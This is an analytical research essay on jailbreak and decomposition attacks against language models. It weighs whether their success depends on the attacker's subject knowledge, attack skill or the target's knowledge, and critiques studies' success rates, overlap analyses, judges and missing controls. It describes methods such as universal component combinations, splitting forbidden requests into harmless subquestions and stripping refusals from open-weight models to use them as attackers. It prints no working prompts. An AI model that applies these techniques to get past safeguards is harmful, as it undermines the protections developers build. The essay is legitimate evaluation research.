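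Most knowledge in chemistry or biology is probably more like the rising time, since those sciences explain facts by relating them to each other. But a practical method can include a detail found by trial and error that can't be inferred from other facts. If the task depends on such a detail, an attacker might reconstruct everything else and still fail.

A secret is safe from inference only if the model's visible output doesn't vary with it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a related game in which an adversary tries to infer a yes-or-no fact about a model's private text, using only the model's harmless outputs. Even a secret unconnected to any subject could leak in this game if it changed how the model wrote. But the adversary knows which private texts are likely and can study the model before choosing a victim, so he needs more preparation than the novice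 in Wei and colleagues' argument.

The other concession is that the attacker, whether a person or a model, needs enough general reasoning to see what an answer implies and what to ask next. An attacker who can't follow a reply has the same beliefs after reading it as before, so the leakage is zero however much the reply contains. Wei and colleagues don't specify how much reasoning is needed. They used an attacker's model with 32 billion parameters, while Glukhov and colleagues got measurable leakage with two much smaller ones. Leakage differed considerably between those two on the same biology questions and target, so it depends on the attacker as well as the target.

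A person who knows no chemistry may still reason very well, but general reasoning and domain expertise are harder to separate in models, because both come largely from training on the same text. An attacker's model that is strong enough to follow the target's answers may already have much of the relevant expertise.

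## The view that skill with models matters more than subject knowledge

Someone who gets a bread recipe out of a model that refuses to discuss bread can probably get a beer recipe in much the same way, without ever having baked or brewed. On this view, attack skill, meaning knowledge of how models behave, sets successful attackers apart. Subject knowledge adds little to the chance of getting past a refusal.

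People who hold this view can accept that the target supplies the content of the answer, but they deny that an attacker needs domain expertise to succeed. The view fits direct attacks best, because refusal is the main obstacle in those attacks, whereas in a decomposition attack the target may never refuse anything.

People who practise red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) mostly seem to treat skill with models as more important than subject knowledge. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed dozens of people who attack language models. The interviewees came from a broad range of backgrounds, and the paper describes their work as a manual craft that depends heavily on teamwork. When Anthropic recruited outsiders to attack one of its filters, it asked applicants how much jailbreaking they had done. Most of the 405 people it invited had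 done some, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners, all of whom had a background in computer science.

These habits are weak evidence that skill with models matters more than subject knowledge. If hardly any chemists attack models, nobody finds out whether chemists would do it better. Many red-teamers also have no use for the answer they extract, so they would not notice if it was wrong.

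### How far beginners get

*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early user study, recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT before and divided them equally into "novices" and "experts". The labels refer only to knowledge of jailbreaking, which participants rated for themselves from 1 to 10, with 6 or above counting as expert. They could make as many attempts as they liked to get GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to write a believable fake news story. Annotators scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer.

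The experts did better. They reached scores of 2 and 3 more often and were more likely to succeed several times, while some novices got only refusals. Part of the experts' advantage was knowing what wouldn't work. Simply asking for the story always failed, but 39 of the 46 novices started that way, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. But other novices got detailed stories, often with approaches they came up with themselves. Their ideas were more varied than those of the experts, most of whom imitated existing jailbreaks.

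Half of each group could also ask ChatGPT for help with writing prompts. Having this option made no clear difference, and Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't need it.

Attack skill helped, but a beginner could pick up enough of it in one session. The study can't show that attack skill matters more than subject knowledge, because the task didn't involve a specialist subject, and anyone who reads the news can tell whether a news story is believable. GPT-3.5 was also an easy target. GPT-4 resisted existing jailbreaks much better in the same researchers' tests.

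### Expert and random combinations

More recently, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested models with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks, all subjects in which domain expertise ought to matter. They collected 67 attack components, mostly from public sources. A program generated 1,000 random combinations of them, and an expert put together 500 by hand. The researchers called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one of the five fields.

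| Target model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

One of the expert's combinations was therefore about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. The expert's combinations also had a higher average success rate on every model, including the two on which no combination was universal.

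Timm and colleagues' account of their method makes it clear that a single experienced red-teamer wrote all 500 of these combinations, choosing components by what tends to work in practice. One passage credits the combinations to "domain experts", which sounds like chemists and biologists, but the subject specialists on the project reviewed requests and did not design attacks.

This makes the result more favourable to the view than it first appears. The red-teamer didn't tailor the combinations to any field, and many of them were universal in three or more fields. One person's experience with models was enough to get past refusals in subjects as different as explosives and computer security, and that person is very unlikely to have been a specialist in all of them.

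Timm and colleagues also asked whether the expert found different weaknesses from the random search. They compared the two methods' average success rates in each of the five fields on the two weaker models, which gave ten pairs of figures. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means both methods rank the ten cases identically. The expert succeeded most where random combinations did, and they conclude that expertise makes attacks on the same weaknesses more effective but doesn't uncover new kinds of weakness.

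That conclusion is probably too strong. Both sets used the same 67 components and the same rules for combining them, so the expert had little opportunity to find anything the random search could not. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, where experience might matter more.

The random search also raises a problem for this view. It needed no judgement from whoever ran it, yet it found a universal jailbreak for an estimated $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those prices assume that the attacker has the researchers' toolkit, which already contains much of their skill. Shukla and colleagues, who designed their automated attack with a non-expert in mind, report average success rates of up to 97% across 15 open-weight models. So attack skill, like domain expertise, can come from somewhere other than the human attacker. Someone with neither might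 do quite well against a weakly protected model by using a program that someone else wrote.

### What makes a model a good attacker

Nobody in these studies tested how much chemistry the human attackers knew. Researchers can easily test an attacker's model by giving it an exam in each subject. For *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and set them to attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker's model had up to 25 attempts at getting the target to fulfil each of 50 forbidden requests. A separate judge model graded all the replies afterwards. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects from physics to law.

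Models with higher scores were better attackers, and their average success rate rose almost in a straight line with the score. Models with higher scores were also harder targets. Panfilov and colleagues combine the two findings in a capability gap:

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

Here a is the attacker's score on the test and t is the target's. The logit makes differences near the top and bottom of the scale count for more, so that moving from 0.89 to 0.99 is a bigger step than moving from 0.20 to 0.30. For a typical target, the line they fitted is

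logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

An attacker's model that scores 60% would succeed on about 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%, about 31% against a target that also scores 60%, and 8% against a target that scores 80%.

Panfilov and colleagues extend their trend line to human attackers by assuming that a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. They predict that human attacks will become less effective as models pass that level. By their formula, such a person would succeed on about 31% of requests against a target with the same score and about 11% against one that scores 95%.

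The results in *AI Security Leaderboard* suggest that this forecast leaves out an important factor, the safeguards that developers build. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 are both much newer than any target in the 2025 experiment, yet 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal on one and none were on the other. Safeguards presumably explain more of that difference than general ability does. Panfilov and colleagues had a hint of this in their own data, where four early Llama models resisted far better than their scores predicted.

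The capability gap alone doesn't separate attack skill from subject knowledge, because a higher score reflects more knowledge of every subject, including chemistry. So Panfilov and colleagues also correlated attack success with scores on each part of the test. Success correlated most strongly with the social-science parts, and generally less with science and engineering. They suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness. This is the most direct evidence for the view, since it compares the two kinds of knowledge in the same attackers.

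They also warn that these correlations "do not establish a causal link", and that a multiple-choice test doesn't directly measure how persuasive a model is. Better models do better on nearly every test, so all the correlations were high, and the argument depends on the differences between them.

Other details weaken the comparison further. The researchers' category of social sciences and other subjects includes law, business, history and health, and knowing a lot about these may not be the same as understanding people. The science scores also look less reliable. When the researchers removed the refusals from one Qwen model, its chemistry score rose by 18 points, while no model's psychology score moved by more than 7. The chemistry score probably depends partly on how the model formats its answers or handles calculations without written working, since removing refusals is unlikely to have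 taught it that much chemistry. An unreliable score correlates less well with anything, so science could look less important than it is.

Panfilov and colleagues reran one of their attacks with 50 requests about catastrophic risks, in principle a harder test. Every attacker's model did better than it had on the original requests, which fits the idea that the difficulty of a subject has little to do with the difficulty of getting past a refusal. But the researchers didn't repeat the comparison of school subjects on these requests, where knowing chemistry would have been most likely to matter.

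During preparation, once the refusals were gone, the attackers' models often answered the forbidden request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target. The researchers had to train them further to reduce this. Evidently some of these models could supply subject knowledge, good or bad, and a more capable one might put some of it into its prompts. A high success rate would then reflect subject knowledge as well as attack skill.

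### Getting past the refusal and getting the answer

The most serious objection to this view is that an attacker can get past a refusal without obtaining a correct and complete answer. A skilled attacker might get the target to write a page-long sourdough recipe with exact weights and times that omits the step in which the dough rises. A judge model that checks for a detailed answer on the right topic would count this as a success. Subject knowledge could therefore have almost no effect on the judge's verdict but still determine whether the attacker gets a recipe that works.

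The studies are open to this objection to different degrees. Yu and colleagues used two measures to study jailbreaks already in circulation, and one counted every reply other than a refusal as a success, even if it contained little or no information. Timm and colleagues were much stricter, requiring a reply to be relevant and usable and to cover at least half of the points on a checklist for that request. But red-teamers without subject expertise checked the automatic grading. For technical requests, they had to decide whether a reply was specific enough for a specialist to assess, which is easier than deciding whether it was right. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly assess accuracy or uplift.

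The checklists also limit what the results can show about the source of the knowledge. The researchers compiled each checklist from the replies of an open-weight model that no longer refused requests. A target model could therefore satisfy a checklist by repeating what an attacker might have got from a downloaded model. This doesn't matter much for comparing safeguards, but it means a universal jailbreak in this test may not have given anyone knowledge that was otherwise hard to get.

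The experiment had also drawn on subject knowledge before the attack began. Half of the 360 requests were technical. A model drafted these, and two specialists reviewed each one and suggested corrections where it made no scientific sense. The red-teamer started from these finished questions, as the planner did in Brown and colleagues' biology test. This objection is limited, though, because the other half had no specialist review. To count as universal, a combination had to succeed on 54 of the 72 requests in a field, so at least 18 successes had to come from the 36 requests that no specialist had reviewed.

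Skill with models and subject knowledge are also less distinct than this view requires. If specialist language itself makes a refusal less likely, as it may have done for Shukla and colleagues, then chemists already have one attack skill because they know how to write like chemists.

Another result from Panfilov and colleagues shows that an attacker without domain expertise would get stuck when picking the best attempt. They let the attacker's model use different judge models to rate its attempts. The choice of judge hardly affected whether any of the 25 attempts at a request succeeded, but when they counted only the attempt the judge ranked highest, better judges did better. They conclude that attackers don't need an expensive judge, because the selection can happen afterwards.

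That works for a researcher who has a reliable grader. A novice with 25 recipes has to choose which one to follow, and skill with models won't help him choose. How much this matters depends on how often a target that has stopped refusing answers correctly. If nearly all 25 recipes are sound, attack skill is enough, because he can pick any of them.

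## What overlap analyses of successful attacks show

All three views can explain a high attack success rate, so the rate alone doesn't favour any of them. An overlap analysis can partly distinguish them by checking, for each request, what the attacker's model could do without the target.

### How the analysis works

Researchers put every forbidden request straight to the attacker's model, and a judge model grades its unaided answers. They also run the full attack on the same requests, and the judge grades those outputs. Every request then falls into one of four groups:

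| | Full attack succeeds | Full attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaided answer succeeds** | Both | Unaided only |
| **Unaided answer fails** | Attack only | Neither |

The requests in the "attack only" group are the target-dependent successes. Their share of everything the attack achieved is

target-dependent share = attack only / (both + attack only).

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 requests about baking, and the attacker's model can answer 60 of the 100 by itself. If the attack succeeds on all 60 of those, the other 20 successes are target-dependent, which is 25% of the 80. If the attack fails on 20 of those 60, only 40 requests are in the "both" group, and the other 40 successes are target-dependent, which is 50%.

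Comparing totals doesn't reveal this difference. Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift as the attack's success rate minus that of the weak model alone, and this uplift is 20 points in both versions of the example.

The groups are also easy to overinterpret. In the "both" group, the target may have supplied the attack's entire answer, even though an attacker with that model didn't need its help. In the "attack only" group, the target may have supplied nothing important, because a full attack usually also gives the attacker's model more steps and more attempts. "Target-dependent" describes a pattern of results, and showing that the target's knowledge caused the pattern takes further evidence.

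### The counts for 126 requests

Wei and colleagues ran an overlap analysis on 126 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that models are supposed to refuse. They chose categories they expected to require substantial domain knowledge. The attacker's model was again the 32-billion-parameter one. An attack counted as successful only if the judge graded it "full success", the highest of four grades.

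| Target model | Both | Neither | Unaided only | Attack only | Target-dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 2 | 2 | 26 | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 2 | 2 | 26 | 21.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 96 | 1 | 2 | 27 | 22.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95 | 2 | 3 | 26 | 21.5% |

The attacker's model succeeded on 98 of the 126 requests (78%) without any target. The full attack succeeded on 27 of the remaining 28 when GPT-oss was the target, and on 26 with each of the other targets.

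The attack solved 93% to 96% of the 28 failures. From this, Wei and colleagues conclude that the target is an "indispensable" source of knowledge, which lets the attack achieve things "strictly beyond" what the attacker's model can do alone.

One argument for the opposite view is that nearly four in five of the attack's successes were on requests the attacker's model could already answer. The attacker didn't need the target for those requests.

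Both calculations are correct. When the attacker's model is stuck, the attack helps 93% to 96% of the time, but 21% to 22% of successful attacks deliver something that model had failed to produce. The second figure is the better guide to how much harm the safeguards failed to prevent. Using the headline success rate of 96% to 98% instead would overestimate that harm more than fourfold, at least for an attacker who has this open-weight model.

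The counts establish that the full attack satisfied the judge more often than a single set of unaided answers did. With Gemini as the target, the two differed on 28 requests, and the full attack did better on 26 of them. If the two were equally good, each of those requests would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about three times in a million.

The four rows of the table are not independent tests, though. The unaided total is 98 in every row, which suggests that the researchers reused one set of unaided answers, so the result depends on the same 28 requests each time. The number of target-dependent successes also hardly changes between targets. If the target's knowledge makes the difference, a more knowledgeable target should be more useful. Perhaps all four targets know enough to answer these requests, or perhaps the improvement comes from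 the attacker's side, which was the same throughout. The counts fit either explanation because there are so few requests and nearly all of them were solved.

The all-or-nothing grade can also hide how much the attacker's model already knew. An unaided bread recipe that lacks only the oven temperature might count as a "partial success". If the attack then gets that temperature from the target, the whole recipe moves into the "attack only" group. Wei and colleagues don't report how many of the 28 unaided failures were near misses.

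### The missing overlap for the pre-planned attack

Wei and colleagues ran a pre-planned attack for comparison, and it fully succeeded on 76% to 82% of the HarmBench requests, depending on the target. That is close to the 78% the attacker's model achieved with no target. Against GPT-oss, the attack solved 96 requests, two fewer than the attacker's model solved alone.

The totals are consistent with pre-planned decomposition adding almost nothing, as one would expect if an attacker who can plan the questions already knows the answers, but they are also consistent with it adding much more. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the pre-planned attack solved 99 requests, and the attacker's model could answer 98 alone. If the attack solved all 98 of those, only one success was target-dependent. But the attack could instead have solved all 28 requests that the model could not answer alone, and failed on 27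 that the model could. The target-dependent share could therefore be anything from 1% to 28%.

The high extreme is unlikely but possible. A model that builds its answer from the target's replies may leave out things it knows, particularly if a reply is vague or missing. An overlap analysis of the pre-planned attack and the unaided answers would settle the matter, but Wei and colleagues don't report one.

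An overlap analysis is reported only for the response-guided attack, where it was needed least because the totals already give a narrow range. That attack solved 122 of 126 requests and the other method solved 98, so the number of target-dependent successes, meaning requests that only the response-guided attack solved, must be between 24 and 28.

On HarmBench, the response-guided attack fully succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points more often than the pre-planned one, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the target's knowledge. If partial successes count too, the gap shrinks to between 3 and 8 points, because the pre-planned attack usually produced something relevant but incomplete.

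The judge graded only about 1% to 5% of the pre-planned outputs as refusals, so outright refusal rarely explains why fixed plans fall short. A refusal of one part could still have left a gap in an otherwise good answer. The response-guided attack might have filled such gaps with details from the target, which would support the oracle view, but its extra attempts may also explain part of its lead.

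### The effect of changing the judge

The main results use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues give the grades of two other judge models for the same attacks. The lead of the response-guided attack over the pre-planned one on HarmBench, in percentage points, depends heavily on which judge did the grading:

| Target model | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5-mini as judge |
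|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.4 | 13.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.0 | 16.7 | 6.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 21.4 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.4 | 13.5 | 5.6 |

With GPT-5-mini, the lead is roughly 6 to 9 points, less than half its earlier size. It falls similarly on the other test set, from 15–21 points to 7–10.

Wei and colleagues describe the judges as highly consistent, with stable rankings and success rates that vary by about 5%. The response-guided attack does beat the pre-planned one under every judge, but the pre-planned attack's success rate on GPT-oss ranges from 75% to 92% depending on the judge, which is far more than 5%.

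Both alternative judges reduced the response-guided attack's lead. GPT-5-mini scored the pre-planned attack higher than the main judge did and the response-guided attack about the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored both attacks lower, and on three of the four targets the response-guided attack's score fell more. One possible reason is that the response-guided attack used the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide when to stop. Its outputs had therefore already passed that judge once, including any that passed by mistake, and a different judge would catch some of those mistakes.

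Judges can disagree much more than this. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. One attack had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, when judged by a check for refusal phrases, but the lowest, 2.7%, when judged by a language model that also looked for specific and convincing content.

A judge's errors distort an overlap analysis more if they are concentrated in one kind of answer than if they are spread evenly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that, even when researchers standardise everything else, comparisons of attack success rates can mislead if the judge's error rates differ between methods or target models. The paper adds that these error rates may depend on the length of an answer. An unaided answer and one assembled from a long series of exchanges could easily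 differ in length and detail, even if they would be equally helpful.

The overlap counts match the success rates with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and Wei and colleagues don't report other judges' grades for the attacker's model's unaided answers. Those grades could change the counts, because using GPT-5-mini as the judge raised the success rate of the pre-planned attack by 6 to 16 points. If it raised the success rate of the unaided answers by as much, the 28 failures would fall to between 8 and 20, and the number of target-dependent successes would also fall.

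### Giving the transcript to a weaker model

In a later appendix test, Wei and colleagues tried to separate the target's knowledge from that of the attacker's model. They kept their usual model for writing the questions but used a much smaller one, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed, to assemble the final answer. The smaller model fully succeeded on 38% of the HarmBench requests on its own and on 78% when it worked from the transcript of questions and replies.

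This is better evidence for the oracle view than the original counts are. The smaller model got something from the transcript that it didn't produce by itself, and its 40-point improvement was twice the stronger model's.

This result is hard to interpret because two models wrote the transcript. The target wrote the replies, but the stronger attacker's model wrote the questions, and that model also scores 78% with no target. The transcript brought the smaller model up to exactly the same score, 98 of 126 requests, though the match may be a coincidence.

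A question can easily contain knowledge. Suppose someone asks why bakers leave a wet dough in the fridge overnight before baking it in a covered pot. A reader learns from the question that the dough should be wet, needs a long cold rest, and should be baked in a pot with a lid. A novice who read only the questions in such a transcript could get most of a recipe from them, even if every reply was useless.

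To address this worry, Wei and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen successful attacks. They report that in all of them the questions followed from the target's replies, and that the assembling model brought in no outside concepts.

The inspection helps, but it can't rule out a contribution from the attacker's model. That model writes its first question before the target has replied, so the question must come from the model's existing knowledge. Later questions can follow from the target's replies and still depend on that knowledge. If a reply about bread mentions yeast, salt, crust and the history of milling, an attacker's model with knowledge of baking will produce a question about the yeast. An inspector would see that the word "yeast" came from the target, but couldn't see why the attacker's model picked it.

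The choice of cases is another weakness. If the overall proportion held, only about 11 of the 50 randomly sampled successes would be target-dependent. The other 39 or so would be requests that the attacker's model could answer alone, so they provide little evidence about where the missing knowledge came from. Inspecting every target-dependent success would have been more useful. Finding no violations in 50 cases is a good result, but a true violation rate of around 6% could still produce it by chance.

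The assembling model could also add content of its own, because it was instructed to fill in the logical connections between the pieces it received. Sometimes that only means adding a "then" or a "because". But if one reply covers mixing the dough and another covers the oven, the connection is that the dough has to rise in between, which a novice doesn't know.

With the smaller assembler, 15% to 20% of requests dropped from full to partial success compared with the original attack. Wei and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker reasoning and partly to gaps in knowledge that kept the smaller model from fully understanding the transcript. So even if the target supplied the missing facts, an assembler with less expertise made less use of them.

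The 38% baseline probably also understates the smaller model's knowledge. The judge put 24% of its unaided answers, about 30 requests, in the category for refusals and answers without useful content. With the transcript, only two fell into that category. As many as 30 of the 50 additional successes could therefore be requests the model had previously refused, despite the attempt to remove its refusals.

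Giving the smaller model the questions without the replies would largely separate these explanations. If its score stayed near 38%, the questions added little knowledge and the target supplied most of it. If the score rose to 60% or 70%, much of the knowledge came from the model that wrote the questions.

### Missing controls

The most obvious weakness in the original comparison is that the full attack had up to five judged attempts, while the unaided model probably had only one, without feedback. Wei and colleagues don't state how many attempts the unaided model had.

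Nguyen and colleagues give the formula for the effect of repeated attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1%, 90 attempts bring the chance to about 60%, although no single attempt has become any better.

The same reasoning applies to the 28 requests that the unaided model failed. Suppose it would succeed on each 20% of the time. Four more attempts would solve about 17 of the 28 (1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%). Its total would rise from 98 to about 115, and target-dependent successes would fall from 26 to about 11. The 20% is invented, and if the model lacks the knowledge, its success rate is close to zero and more attempts would change little. But a single failure on a request can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it is too early to call the 28 requests "strictly beyond" the model.

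Some evidence suggests that repetition matters this much in practice. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 forbidden requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, and none succeeded according to their stricter judge. When they asked for 100 answers to each unchanged request, at least one answer succeeded for half of the requests. The outputs included incoherent and unrelated text, so the judge may have wrongly counted some as successes. In another test, they changed the number of attempts and, for one attack, how the attempts were organised, and an attack that had led another by 32 points then trailed it by 50.

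A fairer comparison uses the first-attempt success rates from Wei and colleagues, which are typically 80% to 95%. These are 2 to 17 percentage points higher than the 78% for unaided answers, while the rates after all five attempts are 18 to 20 points higher. The comparison is rough because the first-attempt rates cover both test sets and the 78% covers only HarmBench.

Feedback from the judge creates its own bias, because the attack continues until the judge approves an answer. If a judge wrongly passes a bad answer 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of five bad answers is 41%. Nguyen and colleagues warn about this effect and recommend that researchers match the number of responses each method may generate. They also point out that methods generating the same number of responses can use different amounts of computation. A fair test would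 give the unaided model five attempts, the judge's feedback and roughly as much computation as the attack used.

Another useful control would replace the target with a copy of the attacker's model, so that the replies could add no outside information. If the attack still succeeded on 96% of requests, the improvement would come from working in steps and making several attempts. If success fell back to 78%, the likely explanation would be that the improvement depended on information from the target. The copy would never refuse, which would make the attack somewhat easier, but this would matter only if the success rate stayed high.

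This control is worth running because working through a question in parts can help a model even without any new information, as may have happened in Glukhov and colleagues' leakage experiment. Similarly, someone who can't immediately say how to make a sourdough loaf may work it out after writing down separately what he remembers about flour, yeast and ovens.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) divides each of 600 harmful requests into five questions and gives every target model the same 3,000 questions. The same model assembles the answers each time, so the attacker's side can't explain why one target leads to better final answers than another. Adding the attacker's model to the list of targets as a control would show how much a safeguarded model contributes beyond what the attacker already had. The design can't test whether a target's replies help the attacker work out what to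 ask next, because the questions are planned in advance.

The remaining control is a target known to lack the relevant knowledge. If an attack extracts a correct bread recipe through a target that has no knowledge of bread, the recipe must have come from somewhere else. Researchers would have to confirm that the knowledge is missing by testing a version of the target that doesn't refuse, since a refusal can look the same as a gap in knowledge. They would also have to watch for confident false replies, which could mislead the attacker's model and cause the attack to fail, making the target's knowledge look more necessary than it is.

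### Requests that the attacker's model can already answer

The unaided score of 78% is high partly because HarmBench's requests are fairly easy to fulfil. Brown and colleagues used a simple jailbreak to test its chemical, biological and cybercrime requests on a range of models, including relatively weak ones, and most scored above 80%. Brown and colleagues argue that internet searches and open-weight models without refusals are enough to solve most tasks in existing safety tests, and that these tests therefore can't measure how much a stronger target adds.

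Wei and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own test and call for benchmarks that exclude every request the attacker's model can answer alone. They are more cautious when discussing limitations in their appendix, where they say they plan to build harder, more specialised tests with stricter success criteria and to try attacker models that know less but can still reason.

Applying the exclusion to the existing results would leave only the 28 requests on which the attacker's model failed unaided, and the full attack's success rate on those would be at least 93%. That rate would overstate the support for the oracle view, because a single failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Some of the 28 are probably requests that the attacker's model usually gets right and happened to get wrong that time. The full attack would solve most of those even if the target contributed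 nothing. A sound filter has to test the attacker's model several times and keep only the requests on which it fails consistently.

Even with a good filter, the result would apply only to the attacker's model that the researchers used. The smaller Llama model solved 48 requests alone and 98 with the transcript, so at least 50 of the 98 successes (51%) depended on outside help. For the stronger model, the share was about 21%. It would presumably be lower still for a more capable open-weight model, even if the target and its safeguards stayed the same.

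## Experiments that vary what the attacker and the target know

Instead of relying on a single attacker's model, researchers can keep one party the same, replace the other, and see whether the result changes.

### Changing one party at a time

Suppose researchers have two attacker's models, only one of which knows much about baking, and two target models that differ in the same way. They run the same attack with all four pairings and count how many of 100 bread recipes come out right. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

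| | Target knows little | Target knows a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's model knows little** | 10 | 60 |
| **Attacker's model knows a lot** | 55 | 70 |

Switching to a knowledgeable target adds 50 correct recipes when the attacker's model has little domain knowledge, but only 15 when it has a lot, because most of the knowledge was already there.

Replacing the attacker or target model to vary its knowledge usually changes other things too. A new target may refuse more often or explain things more clearly, and a more knowledgeable attacker model will probably also ask better questions. A convincing experiment has to change only knowledge, or at least measure the other differences.

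### Dividing the task by hand or by model

In an early experiment of this kind, Jones and colleagues (2024) paired Claude 3 models, the strong targets, with weaker, older open-weight models. The strong model completed harmless subtasks, and the weak one used the results to produce the forbidden output. For 300 tasks that called for a working program with a specified security flaw, a human decided how to divide the work. For another 130 tasks, which involved hacking, the weak model generated the requests for help.

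They also ran each model alone, and ran the divided task with the same model in both roles. The table gives success rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Weak model | Who divided the task | Weak model alone | Weak model in both roles | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Human | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Human | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Human | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |
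| Mistral 7B | Weak model | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Weak model | 10.8% | 8.5% | 21.5% |

Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on none of the first set and 1.5% of the second, because it nearly always refused.

Using a weak model as both attacker and target provides a control that Wei and colleagues' overlap analysis lacks. In this control, working in steps barely helped one weak model and made the others slightly worse. The improvement in the last column must therefore come from something the strong model contributed, whether subject knowledge or programming skill.

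Jones and colleagues conclude that success rises with the quality of both models, but their figures show a much larger effect for the weak model. With Llama 2 70B as the weak model, changing the target from Opus to Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, lowered the success rate only from 42.7% to 39.0%, which is within the margin of error. With Opus as the target, the rate ranged from 4.0% to 49.7% depending on the weak model. Even the smallest target apparently had most of what these tasks required, and success then depended on how well the attacker's side could use it.

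The two ways of dividing the task might look like a test of whether an attack needs human expertise. The largest jump in the table, from 2% to 43%, came from a human plan. But the human and the weak model divided different tasks, and the two weak models that appear in both sets give opposite answers. Mistral gained 25 points from the human's plan and 3 from its own, while Mixtral gained 6 from the human's and 11 from its own. (With only 130 tasks, Mistral's 3 points are four extra successes.)

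The human's plan also required very little expertise. It applied one rule to all 300 tasks, which was to ask for the program without the flaw and add the flaw later. Claude 3 Opus had written the tasks, and they already specified which flaw to include. Without help from a model, some of the researchers struggled to tell whether the finished programs were correct.

To test human expertise properly, researchers would have an expert, a novice and a weak model each break the same tasks into parts. The same target would answer the parts, and the same model would assemble the answers. If the expert's plans did no better than the novice's, domain expertise would not matter for planning.

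### Questions that the attacker's model cannot answer

Jones and colleagues kept tasks that the weak model could do alone, which is why Mistral starts at 24% in the first set. Brown and colleagues removed such tasks. They started with 4,800 machine-written questions and kept the 4,042 for which three strong models agreed on the answer. Of these, they kept the 1,227 that a safety-trained Claude model refused. They then tested two weak open-weight models on the remaining questions and kept only those that the weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 questions in biology.

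The repeated runs make this filter much stricter. If the runs are independent, a question that a weak model gets right half the time has a 19% chance of passing, compared with 50% under a single-run filter. For a question that the model gets right four times in five, the chance falls from 20% to less than 1%.

The remaining questions seem to measure knowledge of biology. Across ten models that seldom refuse, scores on these questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' general strength in biology. The correlation was 0.11 for the older question set from which Brown and colleagues developed theirs.

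The same weak model then attacked seven targets. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the best of four direct attacks for comparison.

| Target model | Asked directly | Best direct attack | Decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% |
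| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

Guessing gives about 25% on questions with four options, and the weak model alone scored close to that. Suppose the attack obtains the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its score s is then k + (1 − k)/4, so

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75.

By this estimate, the decomposition attack obtained the answers to 22% of the questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76% from o3-mini. Working in steps can't explain that difference, because the weak model did so with every target.

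A difference in knowledge may not explain it either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42.0% of the harmless-looking parts and GPT-5 only 48.3%. Brown and colleagues found that success closely followed how many parts a target answered. The direct attacks help separate willingness from knowledge, because the target has to pick the answer itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.3% under the best direct attack, so it knew answers that the decomposition attack failed to get.

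Changing the attacker also raised the score, with the target's knowledge unchanged. Brown and colleagues' trained planner, whose questions also covered more parts, scored 68.8% against o3, up from 52.0%.

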